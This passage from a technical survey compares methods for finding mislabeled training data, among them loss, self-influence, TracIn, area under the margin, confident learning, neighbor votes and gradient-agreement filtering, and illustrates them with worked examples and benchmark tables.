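A small gradient therefore limits self-influence, although in a large network μ may be so close to zero that the bound is useless. A large gradient doesn't guarantee high self-influence. In the example above, suppose the curvature is 1 in the direction of the mislabeled example's gradient and 20 in the direction of the long-featured one's. Dividing by the curvature gives scores of 1.34 and 0.07, which correctly ranks the mislabeled example higher. Curvature is high in directions where many other examples have similar features, so the inverse Hessian can distinguish a long feature vector that is typical of the dataset from one that is unusual.

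### Too early and too late

All three scores fail once the model has memorized the wrong labels, and so does self-influence computed only from the final model. As p(label) approaches 1, the loss is approximately 1 − p(label), EL2N is at most √2 × (1 − p(label)), and the last-layer gradient shrinks too. A wrong label that the model predicts with probability 0.999 has a loss of about 0.001, the same as a correct label predicted with that probability.

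*DiffInf* (2026), which uses self-influence to find bad labels on photographs of faces, states that mislabeled examples keep large gradients near convergence. This can be true only if the model hasn't fully fitted those examples.

How well gradient size separates mislabeled examples from correct ones also depends on the network's design. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compared gradient sizes after training on data with 1% or 5% wrong labels. Mislabeled examples had clearly larger gradients than correct ones in networks with batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network using each batch's statistics. The difference was much smaller in networks without it. The paper interprets large gradients as a sign of memorization, but a perfectly memorized example would have a gradient of zero.

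Scoring too early doesn't work either. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, found that GraNd at initialization mostly reflects the size of the input, and that pruning CIFAR-10 with it was no better than pruning at random. The first version of Paul and colleagues' paper had reported that GraNd could identify important examples before training. Kirsch couldn't replicate this and traced the discrepancy to a software bug, and Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper. Kirsch did replicate their results for EL2N at epoch 20. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022) found both scores unreliable for fine-tuning the language model BERT until after at least one epoch.

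The scores are therefore most useful between these extremes, and the best time to compute them varies with the model and the data. Averaging the scores over epochs is one way to avoid choosing a single time.

### Is self-influence only gradient size?

Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, object that self-influence from TracIn or the influence function is in effect just the size of an example's gradient. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) describes the gradients of mislabeled examples as unusually large and opposite in direction to those of normal examples. Self-influence discards the direction because it compares an example with itself, so it can't reveal a mislabeled example whose gradient is small.

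Gradient size can also mislead when a developer compares two different examples. Ko and colleagues put exact copies of CIFAR-10 test images into the training set and looked for the training example with the most influence on each test image. TracIn ranked the copy first only 2% to 6% of the time. Other images had gradients in a similar direction, and some of those gradients were longer.

Their alternative, Forward-INF, estimates how training on the test example would affect the training example, rather than how the training example affects the test example. For TracIn and the influence function, the two effects are equal because swapping the examples leaves the formulas unchanged. When Ko and colleagues checked this by retraining, the correlation between the two effects was at least 0.97 for single examples in logistic regression, and between 0.86 and 0.98 for groups of examples in a convolutional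 network.

Forward-INF takes a few gradient steps that raise the loss on the chosen test examples, then scores each training example by how much its loss changed. The training examples need only forward passes. In one vision transformer, computing a gradient took up to 11 times as long as a forward pass and used five times the memory. Forward-INF ranked the copied CIFAR-10 images first every time.

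To look for wrong labels, Ko and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and used the training set as the set of examples to unlearn. They expected the loss to change more for wrong labels, which have little support from similar examples. A reviewer who checked the images with the largest changes first would find over 80% of the errors in the first 300 images. Finding as many with the influence function would require checking 75% of the data. The figures make sense if some of the 400 random labels happened to be correct, since 80% of 400 is 320, more than the 300 images checked. If about one in ten was correct, there were around 360 real errors, and at least 96% of the first 300 images were mislabeled.

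This is a strong result on a small dataset, but it doesn't establish that gradient size was the problem. After 100 epochs on 2,000 images, the network had probably memorized many of the wrong labels, which would explain why an influence function that uses only the final model did little better than chance. TracIn's self-influence is also based on gradient size, yet with earlier checkpoints it found most of the much subtler errors in Garima and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. Ko and colleagues' detection test didn't include loss as a baseline. If Forward-INF unlearned one example at a time with a small step size α, that example's loss would rise by about α‖g‖², so the score would again measure gradient size. Any advantage has to come from larger steps or from unlearning many examples together.

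### Loss against influence

Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence has a better theoretical basis than the loss because it reflects how much the model has to change to fit an example. They don't compare the two experimentally, but Tan and colleagues do, in the experiments with 20% random errors described in the previous section. The table gives the share of errors found in the top 20% of each ranking. A random ranking would find 20% of them.

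| Signal | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 28.7% | 21.2% | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Influence function | 42.2% | 21.1% | 19.1% | 67.2% |
| TracIn self-influence | 79.5% | 76.3% | 46.4% | 78.4% |

On Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, the influence function was no better than the loss, and both were close to chance. TracIn did far better, so most of the benefit for images seems to come from using checkpoints saved throughout training. A fairer test would also compute the loss at those checkpoints.

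An experiment on GSM8K, a set of math problems, provides better evidence that influence itself helps. Tan and colleagues changed some of the answers to other numbers, then fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on the problems. The influence function found more than twice as many of these errors as the loss did, without using earlier checkpoints. But the comparison doesn't include plain gradient size, so the advantage may not come from the inverse Hessian.

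The methods also used different amounts of compute. Computing the loss takes one forward pass per example, while full TracIn computes a gradient for each example at every checkpoint. At the ratio Ko and colleagues measured, TracIn with five checkpoints could take up to 55 times as long as computing the loss once.

No test seems to have compared loss and influence at equal compute for finding errors. The closest is *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), which chose helpful examples for fine-tuning language models. When the budget covered only training, a gradient-based method called LESS consistently did best, followed by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. But LESS wasn't worth its compute at small budgets once the budget also had to cover scoring the data. In one setup, it beat ordinary fine-tuning only when 20 tasks shared the computed gradients, and someone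 who cleans a dataset once has no such tasks to share them with. An equal-compute test would be easy for last-layer self-influence, though, because the forward passes that compute the loss also provide everything needed for self-influence.

### Early loss with an influence check

MisDetect, by Deng and colleagues, uses the loss to pick candidate mislabeled examples and influence to check them. After every three epochs of training, it marks examples with a loss more than one standard deviation above the mean as candidates and adds those more than one standard deviation below the mean to a clean pool.

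The method then trains a model on the clean pool and estimates how far adding each candidate would move that model's parameters:

‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)‖ / n,

where θ, H and n are the parameters, Hessian and number of examples for the clean pool. It removes the candidates that would move the parameters furthest and starts another round. Because the clean-pool model hasn't trained on the candidates, it can't have memorized their labels. On the three datasets tested, this found errors more accurately than the usual influence function on a model trained with all the data.

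To decide when to stop, MisDetect divides each example's loss by the total and computes the entropy of these shares, which is high when the loss is spread evenly. While the model learns the correct labels, the loss concentrates on fewer examples, so the entropy falls. The entropy rises when the model starts fitting wrong labels too, and the rounds end after three consecutive epochs of increase. A separate classifier then checks the remaining examples for wrong labels, using their early losses and their nearest neighbors' labels.

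On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the full method reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for Cleanlab, a widely used implementation of confident learning, and 0.62 for one round of early loss. Deng and colleagues measured the influence check separately on census data, where it contributed only a small part of the improvement. It raised F1 by about 3%, compared with 7.6% for the final classifier.

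The method needs a rough estimate of the error rate to decide how many examples to remove in each round. For example, if the rate is between 10% and 30%, it removes 4% of the data each time. In 12 of the 15 test datasets, Deng and colleagues injected the errors at random, which suits the small-loss assumption. Mistakes that annotators make consistently could end up in the clean pool.

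## Signals from the course of training

The loss is most useful for only part of a training run, and a developer rarely knows which part. The developer can instead record the model's output on each example at every epoch and summarize that record in one number. Most signals based on these training dynamics take almost no extra compute, because training already produces the outputs.

### Shared patterns before isolated errors

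These signals rely on the early-learning premise that a network first fits patterns shared by many examples and only later memorizes labels that conflict with them. The small-loss assumption is based on the same premise. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang et al., 2020) gives the example of a bird photograph labeled "dog". The correctly labeled birds outweigh it, so the model predicts "bird" for it for much of training.

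The evidence for the premise is good, at least for random errors. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared networks trained on real images with networks trained on random labels or random inputs, and concluded that networks learn simple, shared patterns before they memorize. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) found that a network at first predicts the true class even for many mislabeled examples, then switches to predicting the recorded labels. It also proved that this happens in simple linear models. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyzes a simplified setting in which each input combines a signal with random noise. In that setting, the model's prediction still differs from the recorded label for every mislabeled example at the end of the first stage of training.

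The premise is weaker when errors resemble one another, because a repeated error is a shared pattern. Wei and colleagues compared the human errors in their CIFAR-10 labels with synthetic errors with the same transition matrix. Networks memorized the human errors more easily, probably because people mislabel images that look like another class. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) notes that methods built on the premise often work better on uniform noise than on class-dependent or feature-dependent noise.

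Pretrained models can also pass very quickly through the period when loss separates wrong labels from correct ones. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with the noisiest set of human labels, 40% of them wrong. The loss detected the errors with an AUROC of 0.98 after two epochs but only 0.76 after 40, when the model reproduced 99% of the wrong labels. Losses recorded late, or averaged over a long run, may come mostly from a model that has already memorized the errors.

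### Definitions and a worked example

Let mₜ be the margin of an example after epoch t, pₜ the probability of its recorded label, and T the number of epochs. A positive margin means that the model predicts the recorded label. The main signals are

area under the margin (AUM): (1/T) Σₜ mₜ

mean confidence: p̄ = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ

variability of confidence: √[(1/T) Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)²]

forgetting count: the number of epochs t with mₜ > 0 and mₜ₊₁ < 0

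time learned: the first epoch t with mₜ > 0

variance of gradients: (1/d) Σⱼ Varₜ(∂zₜ/∂xⱼ).

In the last formula, zₜ is the logit of the recorded label, xⱼ is one of the d numbers in the input, such as a pixel's brightness, and Varₜ is the variance over checkpoints. These gradients measure how the prediction changes with the input, whereas the gradients used for influence are taken with respect to the model's parameters. The original method also standardizes the scores within each class.

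AUM is an average, although the "area" in its name (area under the margin) suggests a sum. Mean confidence and variability come from dataset cartography, which plots every example by these two numbers. Mislabeled examples tend to have low mean confidence. A stricter version of the time learned counts an example as learned only after several correct predictions in a row.

The table follows three examples for five epochs. To keep the probabilities simple, it assumes two classes, so pₜ = 1/(1 + e^(−mₜ)).

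| | Clean | Hard but correct | Mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, epoch 1 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Margin, epoch 2 | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Margin, epoch 3 | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| Margin, epoch 4 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Margin, epoch 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| AUM | 3.8 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Mean confidence | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Variability | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Forgetting count | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Time learned | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Epochs misclassified | 0 | 2 | 4 |

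By epoch 5 the model has memorized the wrong label, and the mislabeled example has a larger margin than the hard example. A developer who looked only at the final model would therefore check the hard example first. AUM, mean confidence and the time learned all rank the mislabeled example first. Variability barely distinguishes it from the hard example.

The forgetting count does worst because the model forgets the hard example once but never forgets the mislabeled one. A model has to learn a label before it can forget it, and it learns the wrong label only at the end. Researchers usually give the highest count to examples that are never learned, but the mislabeled example is eventually learned, so it doesn't get that count. Counting the epochs in which the model gets an example wrong avoids the problem. Second-split forgetting, a later variant of the forgetting count that continues training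 on different data, is meant to separate mislabeled examples from rare ones.

### The difference from TracIn

The signals above track the model's output on one example at a time. A low AUM, for instance, suggests that an example's label is wrong but doesn't show which predictions the label has damaged. TracIn also uses checkpoints, but it takes the dot product of two examples' gradients, so it can estimate which other examples a training example helps or harms.

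When TracIn compares an example with itself, it hardly differs from signals based on training dynamics, because last-layer self-influence also summarizes the model's prediction errors on one example. Self-influence computed at each epoch is likewise a record of training dynamics.

Li and colleagues compared TracIn with the loss at an early checkpoint, which Tan and colleagues had not done. For TracIn, they summed self-influence over checkpoints from epochs 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40. The loss at epoch 2 alone had a higher AUROC in seven of eight image settings, and in the other it was lower by only 0.001. With 60% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the loss had an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for TracIn. The loss at a well-chosen epoch can therefore find wrong labels at least as well as TracIn, but one has to know which epoch to use.

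### How AUM sets its cutoff

A ranking doesn't show where the wrong labels stop. Zero might seem a natural cutoff for AUM, but in CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labeled images had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues instead estimate the cutoff by adding errors of their own:

1. Pick N/(c + 1) of the N training examples at random, where c is the number of classes, and give them all an invented extra class. For 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, this is about 4,090.
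2. Train the network until its step size would first drop, about halfway through a normal run, and compute the AUM of every example.
3. Find the 99th percentile of AUM among the examples with the invented class.
4. Flag every other example with an AUM at or below this value.
5. Repeat with a different random selection, to check the examples that had the invented class the first time.

The two half-length runs take about as much compute as one normal run. Assigning examples to an invented class guarantees that their new labels are wrong, whereas choosing an existing class at random might correct a mislabeled example.

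Nothing in the images distinguishes the invented class from the others, so the network can learn these labels only by memorizing them. The method assumes that the same is true of real errors, which is reasonable for isolated errors but not for repeated ones.

A rough calculation shows the problem. Suppose a dataset has ten classes and 40% of the bird photographs have wrong labels. Assume that the network hasn't memorized anything and has only learned how often each label occurs with birds. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which gives these margins:

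| Label on a bird photograph | Its probability | Probability of "bird" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented class | 0.09 | 0.55 | −1.79 |
| Wrong label, errors spread over nine classes | 0.04 | 0.55 | −2.60 |
| Wrong label, all errors are "dog" | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.41 |

When the errors are spread out, the mislabeled examples score below the invented class and AUM flags them. When every wrong label is "dog", they score well above it and AUM misses them. The real cutoff is the 99th percentile, which is higher than this average and so flags more examples. That may be why AUM still had high precision and recall in Pleiss and colleagues' tests when 20% of labels moved to one neighboring class. Recall fell at 30% and 40%. On CIFAR-10 at 40%, removing the flagged images left the test error at 41.3%, compared with 43.7% without cleaning and 16.0% for the best competing method.

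Pleiss and colleagues suspect that such heavy systematic noise is uncommon in practice. RVL-CDIP may be a counterexample, since many of the documents labeled as letters are memos.

### The original AUM experiments

The main tests in 2020 used ResNet-32, a 32-layer network, and uniform label noise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class set of small photographs). Precision and recall were consistently at least 90% when much of the data was mislabeled. Every method tested had the most difficulty with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet when there was little noise.

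Removing the images AUM flagged in CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% of a network trained only on the correctly labeled images. The benefit was smaller on data without injected errors. AUM flagged 13% of the original CIFAR-100 training set, and removing those images lowered the error from 33.0% to 31.8%. On ImageNet, AUM flagged 2.7% of the images, and the error rose slightly after they were removed, from 24.2% to 24.4%.

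Averaging over epochs also made the ranking more stable. AUM rankings from networks of different depths and designs had a rank correlation above 0.98, compared with about 0.75 for rankings by the margin or training loss at a single point in training. Self-influence rankings changed much more when Bejan and colleagues changed the model.

### Comparisons since 2025

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) splits each detection method into a measure of disagreement with the label and a way of combining that measure over epochs, then tests many of the combinations. The table gives the share of wrong labels that a reviewer would miss after checking as many examples as there are errors, so lower is better. In the "paired" column, all mislabeled examples from a given class have the same wrong label.

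| Signal | CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | CIFAR-100, 20% paired | CIFAR-10, 9% human | Food photographs, 19% web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, last epoch | 9.0% | 49.3% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| Loss, mean | 7.5% | 47.1% | 26.3% | 36.2% |
| Mean confidence | 7.6% | 41.4% | 25.2% | 33.1% |
| AUM | 7.1% | 22.2% | 23.9% | 37.7% |
| Epochs misclassified | 7.6% | 17.7% | 23.8% | 33.4% |
| Time learned | 19.2% | 25.8% | 47.1% | 42.8% |
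| Margin of mean probabilities | 7.2% | 17.7% | 23.4% | 35.1% |

Averaging the loss over epochs beat using only the last epoch's loss in all four columns. It did so even though training stopped when accuracy on a noisy validation set peaked, which limited the network's time to memorize errors. The time at which an example was learned did poorly as a signal, perhaps because one early prediction that happens to match a wrong label is enough to make that label look learned.

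With paired errors, the choice of signal matters more than the averaging. Suppose a model gives a difficult but correct label a probability of 0.15 and each of 17 other classes 0.05. On another example, it gives the wrong recorded label 0.2 and the true class 0.75. The loss is higher for the correct label (1.90 against 1.61), so ranking by loss makes that label more suspect. The margin ranks the two correctly, at 1.10 for the correct label and −1.32 for the wrong one, because it compares the recorded label with only the most likely other class.

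The signal in the last row averages the predicted probabilities over epochs, then computes a margin from the logarithms of those averages. Pickler and colleagues recommend this new combination because it was near the top in all their settings, though not always the best. Even the best signals in the table missed 23% to 33% of human and web errors.

*LEMON* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) reports results that also depend on where the errors come from. AUM and mean confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.98 on CIFAR-10 with human errors and 0.92 on CIFAR-100. On two sets of photographs with labels from the web, the scores were between 0.70 and 0.85. For image captions, where the label is a sentence, mean confidence was close to chance on three of four datasets.

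*LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026) compared more of these signals on a set of medical scans with 20% uniform noise. Variance of gradients had an AUROC of 0.91, AUM 0.87, dataset cartography 0.84 and forgetting 0.60. The low figure for forgetting fits the worked example, but it comes from only one dataset.

### Learned scores and loss curves

LiNC itself learns a score during training instead of computing one afterwards. Each example has a trust value α, which starts at 1. The model trains toward a mixture of its own predicted probabilities p and the recorded label y:

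target = (1 − α) p + α y.

Training adjusts α along with the model. The derivative of the loss with respect to α is

−ln p(label) − entropy(p),

where the entropy is high when the model is unsure. (The calculation treats the p in the target as fixed.) Trust therefore falls if the loss on the recorded label is higher than the model's uncertainty would explain. If the model gives the recorded label 0.05 and another class 0.95, the loss is 3.0 and the entropy 0.2, so trust falls quickly. If it gives both classes 0.5, the loss and the entropy are equal and this term leaves trust unchanged. An ambiguous example thus loses less trust than one the model confidently contradicts.

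After five epochs, LiNC sorts the trust values into noisy, ambiguous and clean groups and relabels only the examples in the noisy group. Its AUROC on the medical scans was 0.98. LiNC still depends on early learning, because the trust value of a wrong label will rise if the model already predicts that label.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) shows why the entropy of a model's predictions isn't enough by itself to identify mislabeled images. In photographs of skin lesions and retinas, entropy generally stayed high during training for mislabeled images and fell for correctly labeled ones, but it also stayed high for some difficult images with correct labels. Entropy doesn't depend on the recorded label, so it can't show whether a prediction conflicts with that label. Predictions for mislabeled images mostly kept disagreeing with their labels, while predictions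 for difficult, correctly labeled images sometimes agreed and sometimes didn't.

Other methods use the shape of the whole loss curve. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) fine-tunes a pretrained network to classify diseases and summarizes each image's losses with six features, including the average over the first few epochs and the averages before and after the main drop. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) computes each video frame's loss at the checkpoint from every epoch and uses those losses to flag frames that are mislabeled or out of order. The model doesn't train on that video, so the method can also check new data.

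Choosing features by hand may discard useful information. In 2023, Jia and colleagues instead gave the raw training record to an LSTM, a type of network for sequences. *ChronoSelect* (2025) keeps a running average of the model's predictions for each example in four stages and sorts examples into clean, boundary and noisy groups. DynaCor, which Pickler and colleagues describe but did not test, deliberately corrupts some labels and trains a small network to recognize the corrupted examples from their training dynamics. Like AUM's invented class, this method works only to the extent that the deliberate errors resemble the real ones.

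### Coordinates instead of classes

Some labels are positions, for which there is no margin or predicted class. Doctors look for early signs of neurological problems in how premature babies move, and a pose-estimation model can track these movements by locating the joints in a video. Neonatologists mark the joints by hand to train such a model, and a misplaced mark can look like a movement the baby didn't make.

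Cardinale, Proietti and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot in 2D Infants' Pose Estimation*, recorded the squared-error loss on every marked joint over 210 epochs and computed two features:

drop = (highest loss − lowest loss)/(highest loss + lowest loss)

timing = (epoch of lowest loss − epoch of highest loss)/(number of epochs).

The loss on a correct mark usually keeps falling until late in training, so both values are high. K-means clustering divides the marks into two groups, and the group with lower values is suspect. The researchers randomly shifted 3% to 21% of the marks in frames from videos of 46 babies. Across three networks, the method detected the shifted marks with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for choosing marks by their loss at a single point in training.

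Despite those figures, Cardinale, Moccia and colleagues (2026) name low precision as the method's main limitation in a follow-up a month later, *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation*. Blurred or hidden joints also have high, unstable losses, so the method flagged many correct marks.

The follow-up turns the check into a classification task. A network receives the image and the marked position, and predicts the type of joint and whether it is on the left or right. If a mark for an elbow lies on the blanket, the image around it doesn't look like an elbow, so the cross-entropy stays high. The researchers computed the drop and timing for both predictions and clustered the marks as before.

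On frames from 65 babies with randomly shifted marks, F1 was 0.90 to 0.91 at error rates from 10% to 40%, compared with 0.56 to 0.67 for the earlier method. When the researchers swapped left and right instead, F1 fell from 0.89 at 10% to 0.70 at 40%. Swapped marks are consistent with one another, so as their share approaches half, the network can no longer learn which side is which. The timing feature for joint type was useless for finding swaps, with an F1 of 0.001, because a left elbow marked as a right elbow still has the correct joint type.

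The researchers also used COCO, a varied collection of everyday photographs, to test whether removing the flagged marks improves a pose model. Removal raised average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.544 to 0.618 when 20% of the marks had been shifted, but lowered it from 0.633 to 0.601 when 10% had been. The researchers attribute the drop to k-means, which tends to form groups of similar size and so flags too many correct marks when errors are rare. A developer who expects few errors would probably do better to have someone check the flagged marks than to delete them automatically.

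## Signals from agreement between models, neighbours and gradients

Loss and training dynamics come from a model that was trained on the example, so a wrong label can look fine once the model has memorized it. Another approach is to check whether the label agrees with the rest of the data. This can mean comparing the label with the predictions of models that weren't trained on the example, comparing it with the labels of similar examples, or comparing the example's gradient with those of other examples.

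### Models that did not see the example

The oldest approach trains several models on part of the data and uses their predictions to check the labels of the rest. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011; first published in 1999) uses several learning algorithms as filters. A majority filter removes an example if more than half of the models predict a different label, while a consensus filter removes it only if they all do.

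Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and each of three models contradicts 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the correct ones. If the models make their mistakes independently, the filters remove these numbers of examples:

| Filter | Wrong labels removed | Correct labels removed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 80 | 180 |
| Majority of three | 90 | 94 |
| Consensus of three | 51 | 7 |

Brodley and Friedl found the same trade-off on five datasets. They recommend consensus filters when data is scarce and majority filters when it is plentiful.

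Voting adds nothing if the models all make the same mistakes, which is likely when they all learn from the same flawed labels. For example, even a consensus of Larson and Leach's 45 classifiers would have accepted the wrong label "advertisement" on 43 of the "image not available" pages.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, proposed a finer measure than a vote, the consistency score or C-score:

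C(z) = the probability that a model trained on n random examples, not including z, predicts the label of z, averaged over n.

The C-score estimate uses 2,000 networks trained at each of nine subset sizes, from 10% to 90% of the dataset. Each network helps score every example outside its own training subset. Without this sharing, scoring CIFAR-10 would require over two trillion networks. The C-score uses only networks that weren't trained on the example being scored, while memorization values also use networks that were.

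A low C-score means that the rest of the data doesn't support the label, but the label may still be right. The lowest-scoring CIFAR images included mislabeled and ambiguous ones, but also unusual images with correct labels, such as a burning "forest". On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, removing the lowest-scoring images improved the model at first. Accuracy fell after about 10,000 removals, when rare but correctly labeled images started to be removed too.

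C-scores from four convolutional networks had rank correlations above 0.91 with each other, but these networks are similar and may share biases. Most developers don't need to train thousands of networks, because mean confidence over a single training run had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the C-score.

### Confident learning

Confident learning needs only a few models. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, split the data into four parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other three. They then compute a threshold for each class j, which is the average predicted probability of j among the nⱼ examples labeled j:

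tⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σ pⱼ(x).

An example probably belongs to class j if pⱼ(x) is at least tⱼ. If several classes meet their thresholds, the method picks the one with the highest probability. If none do, it leaves the example out of the count.

Take ten documents, six labeled "letter" and four labeled "memo":

| Recorded label | Predicted probability of that label | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.70 |
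| Memo | 0.55, 0.55, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40 |

The first four documents labeled as letters reach the letter threshold. The other two have memo probabilities of 0.45 and 0.95, so they are probably memos. Three of the documents labeled as memos reach the memo threshold, and the last has a letter probability of 0.90, so it is probably a letter.

| | Probably a letter | Probably a memo |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as letter | 4 | 2 |
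| Recorded as memo | 1 | 3 |

The two documents in the upper right and the one in the lower left are the suspected errors, so the estimated error rate is 30%. If some documents had reached neither threshold, the method would have scaled up the counts in each row to add up to the number of documents with that label before estimating the rate.

The thresholds matter because this model predicts memos with less confidence than letters. A rule that compared the label with the more probable class would miss the letter with a probability of 0.55 and flag the memo with a probability of 0.40, which is typical for a memo here.

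Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds exactly the wrong labels under certain conditions. The chance of an error must depend only on the true class, and each label must be more likely for its own class than for any other. The predicted probabilities can be inaccurate as long as they fall on the right side of the thresholds.

Real errors often violate the first condition. If annotators mislabel most documents of one kind, models trained on the other three parts of the data learn the same mistake. This may be why confident learning missed most of the wrong labels in Larson and Leach's test pages. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors confident learning finds and those people recognize.

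### Calibrating the model

Class thresholds allow for a model that is less confident about some classes. Calibration does this more generally by adjusting the model's probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* tested calibration in 2025 on 19 text and tabular datasets labeled by imperfect rules. The researchers ranked examples by AUM, by loss, and by the average probability and share of votes from models not trained on them. They removed the most suspect examples, trained a new classifier and measured its test loss.

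Without calibration, filtering with these signals removed too many examples from small classes. In a set of text messages, about 90% of them legitimate, the five messages ranked as most suspect by AUM were all labeled "spam", but three of those labels were correct. After calibration, the top five included spam messages that the rules had labeled legitimate.

Calibration significantly lowered the test loss for all four signals. When the signal was the average probability, one form of calibration lowered the loss on 12 datasets, raised it on 4 and made no difference on 3. On Amazon reviews the loss fell from 0.59 to 0.35. Simply centering the probabilities for each class had little effect.

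The calibration set had verified labels, which seems to matter a lot. When its labels had the same kinds of errors as the training data, calibration made the results worse about as often as it improved them. The paper nevertheless calls calibration "consistently beneficial". A few dozen verified examples were enough to help, and going beyond a few hundred added little. Because the researchers measured the final classifier, the results don't show directly whether calibration found more errors.

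### Similar examples

Another option is to compare an example's label with those of its k most similar examples and flag it if most of them differ. Similarity is usually measured by distance in a feature space, such as the output of a pretrained network. SimiFeat, the method in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021), works this way and doesn't train a model on the noisy labels.

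It relies on a condition called (k, δ) label clusterability, which requires an example and its k nearest neighbors to share a true class with probability at least 1 − δ. The condition gets harder to meet as k grows, so *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) requires it only for the two nearest neighbors. But a vote among few neighbors is unreliable if their labels may be wrong. Suppose there are two classes and all five neighbors of an example share its true class. If each neighbor has an independent 20% chance of being mislabeled, the majority label is right 94% of the time, but at 40% this falls to 68%.

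The condition fails in sparse neighborhoods. If a dataset has only three photographs of okapis, each has at most two other okapis among its ten nearest neighbors. The vote will probably flag all three photographs, even if their labels are correct and the features are excellent. George and colleagues point out that where there are few examples and their labels are mixed, it is impossible to tell from the data alone whether a label is wrong or the example is unusual.

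The choice of feature space also matters. When Jiang and colleagues predicted C-scores from distances between raw pixels, their best rank correlation was 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on CIFAR-100. Features from a network trained on the noisy labels work better at first but can deteriorate. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li and colleagues used a vote among ten neighbors to flag CIFAR-10 images, 39% of which had wrong labels. The vote flagged 45% of the images after two epochs of training but only 9% after 40. By then, the network had memorized wrong labels, which moved the features of mislabeled images away from their true classes.

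*LEMON*, by Zhang and colleagues, extends the idea to image captions. It uses CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same feature space, and adds up three distances:

score = distance from the image to its caption
+ β × average distance from the caption to the captions of similar images
+ γ × average distance from the image to the images with similar captions.

If a photograph of a train has a caption about a plane, similar photographs will have captions about trains, and similar captions will belong to photographs of planes. The averages over these neighbors give less weight to distant ones and to those whose own photograph and caption match poorly.

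Zhang and colleagues proved that a simplified neighbor score beats chance under fairly mild conditions. Some of an example's neighbors must be correctly labeled, some must have the same meaning as the example, and images with different meanings must be further apart on average than images with the same meaning. But the proof assumes that every example has the same share of mislabeled neighbors, so it doesn't cover errors that cluster together.

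In tests on four caption datasets, the neighbors added little to the distance between image and caption. The full score's AUROC was between 0.3 points lower and 6.3 points higher than that of the distance alone. These results used β, γ and other settings tuned on verified examples. With fixed settings, the full score was worse on three of the four datasets.

The largest gain was on chest X-rays paired with radiology reports, where the full score reached 0.70. Training CLIP from scratch on the noisy X-ray data raised the score to 0.77, so suitable features mattered at least as much as the neighbors.

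On CIFAR-10 with human labeling errors, LEMON and a plain neighbor vote both had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for SimiFeat and 0.90 for confident learning. This comparison probably understates SimiFeat and confident learning, because Zhang and colleagues used versions that only give a yes or no for each label. When Li and colleagues ranked the same kind of labels by confident learning's probabilities, the AUROC was 0.97.

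### Gradients that point the same way

AGRA, from Sedova, Zellinger and Roth (2023), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Adaptive Gradient-Based Outlier Removal*, checks each example just before the model trains on it. It draws a second batch at random from the training data and computes the cosine similarity between the example's gradient g and the batch's average gradient b:

cos(g, b) = (g · b) / (‖g‖ ‖b‖).

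If the result is zero or negative, AGRA leaves the example out of that training step but may use it in a later epoch. George and colleagues describe the second batch as excluding the example, but in the original algorithm, Sedova and colleagues sample the batch independently, so it could include the example by chance.

The dot product g · b depends on both the direction and the length of g, while the cosine depends only on the direction. The table compares four gradients with b = (1, 0).

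| Gradient | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| (−0.7, 2.4) | 2.5 | −0.7 | −0.28 |

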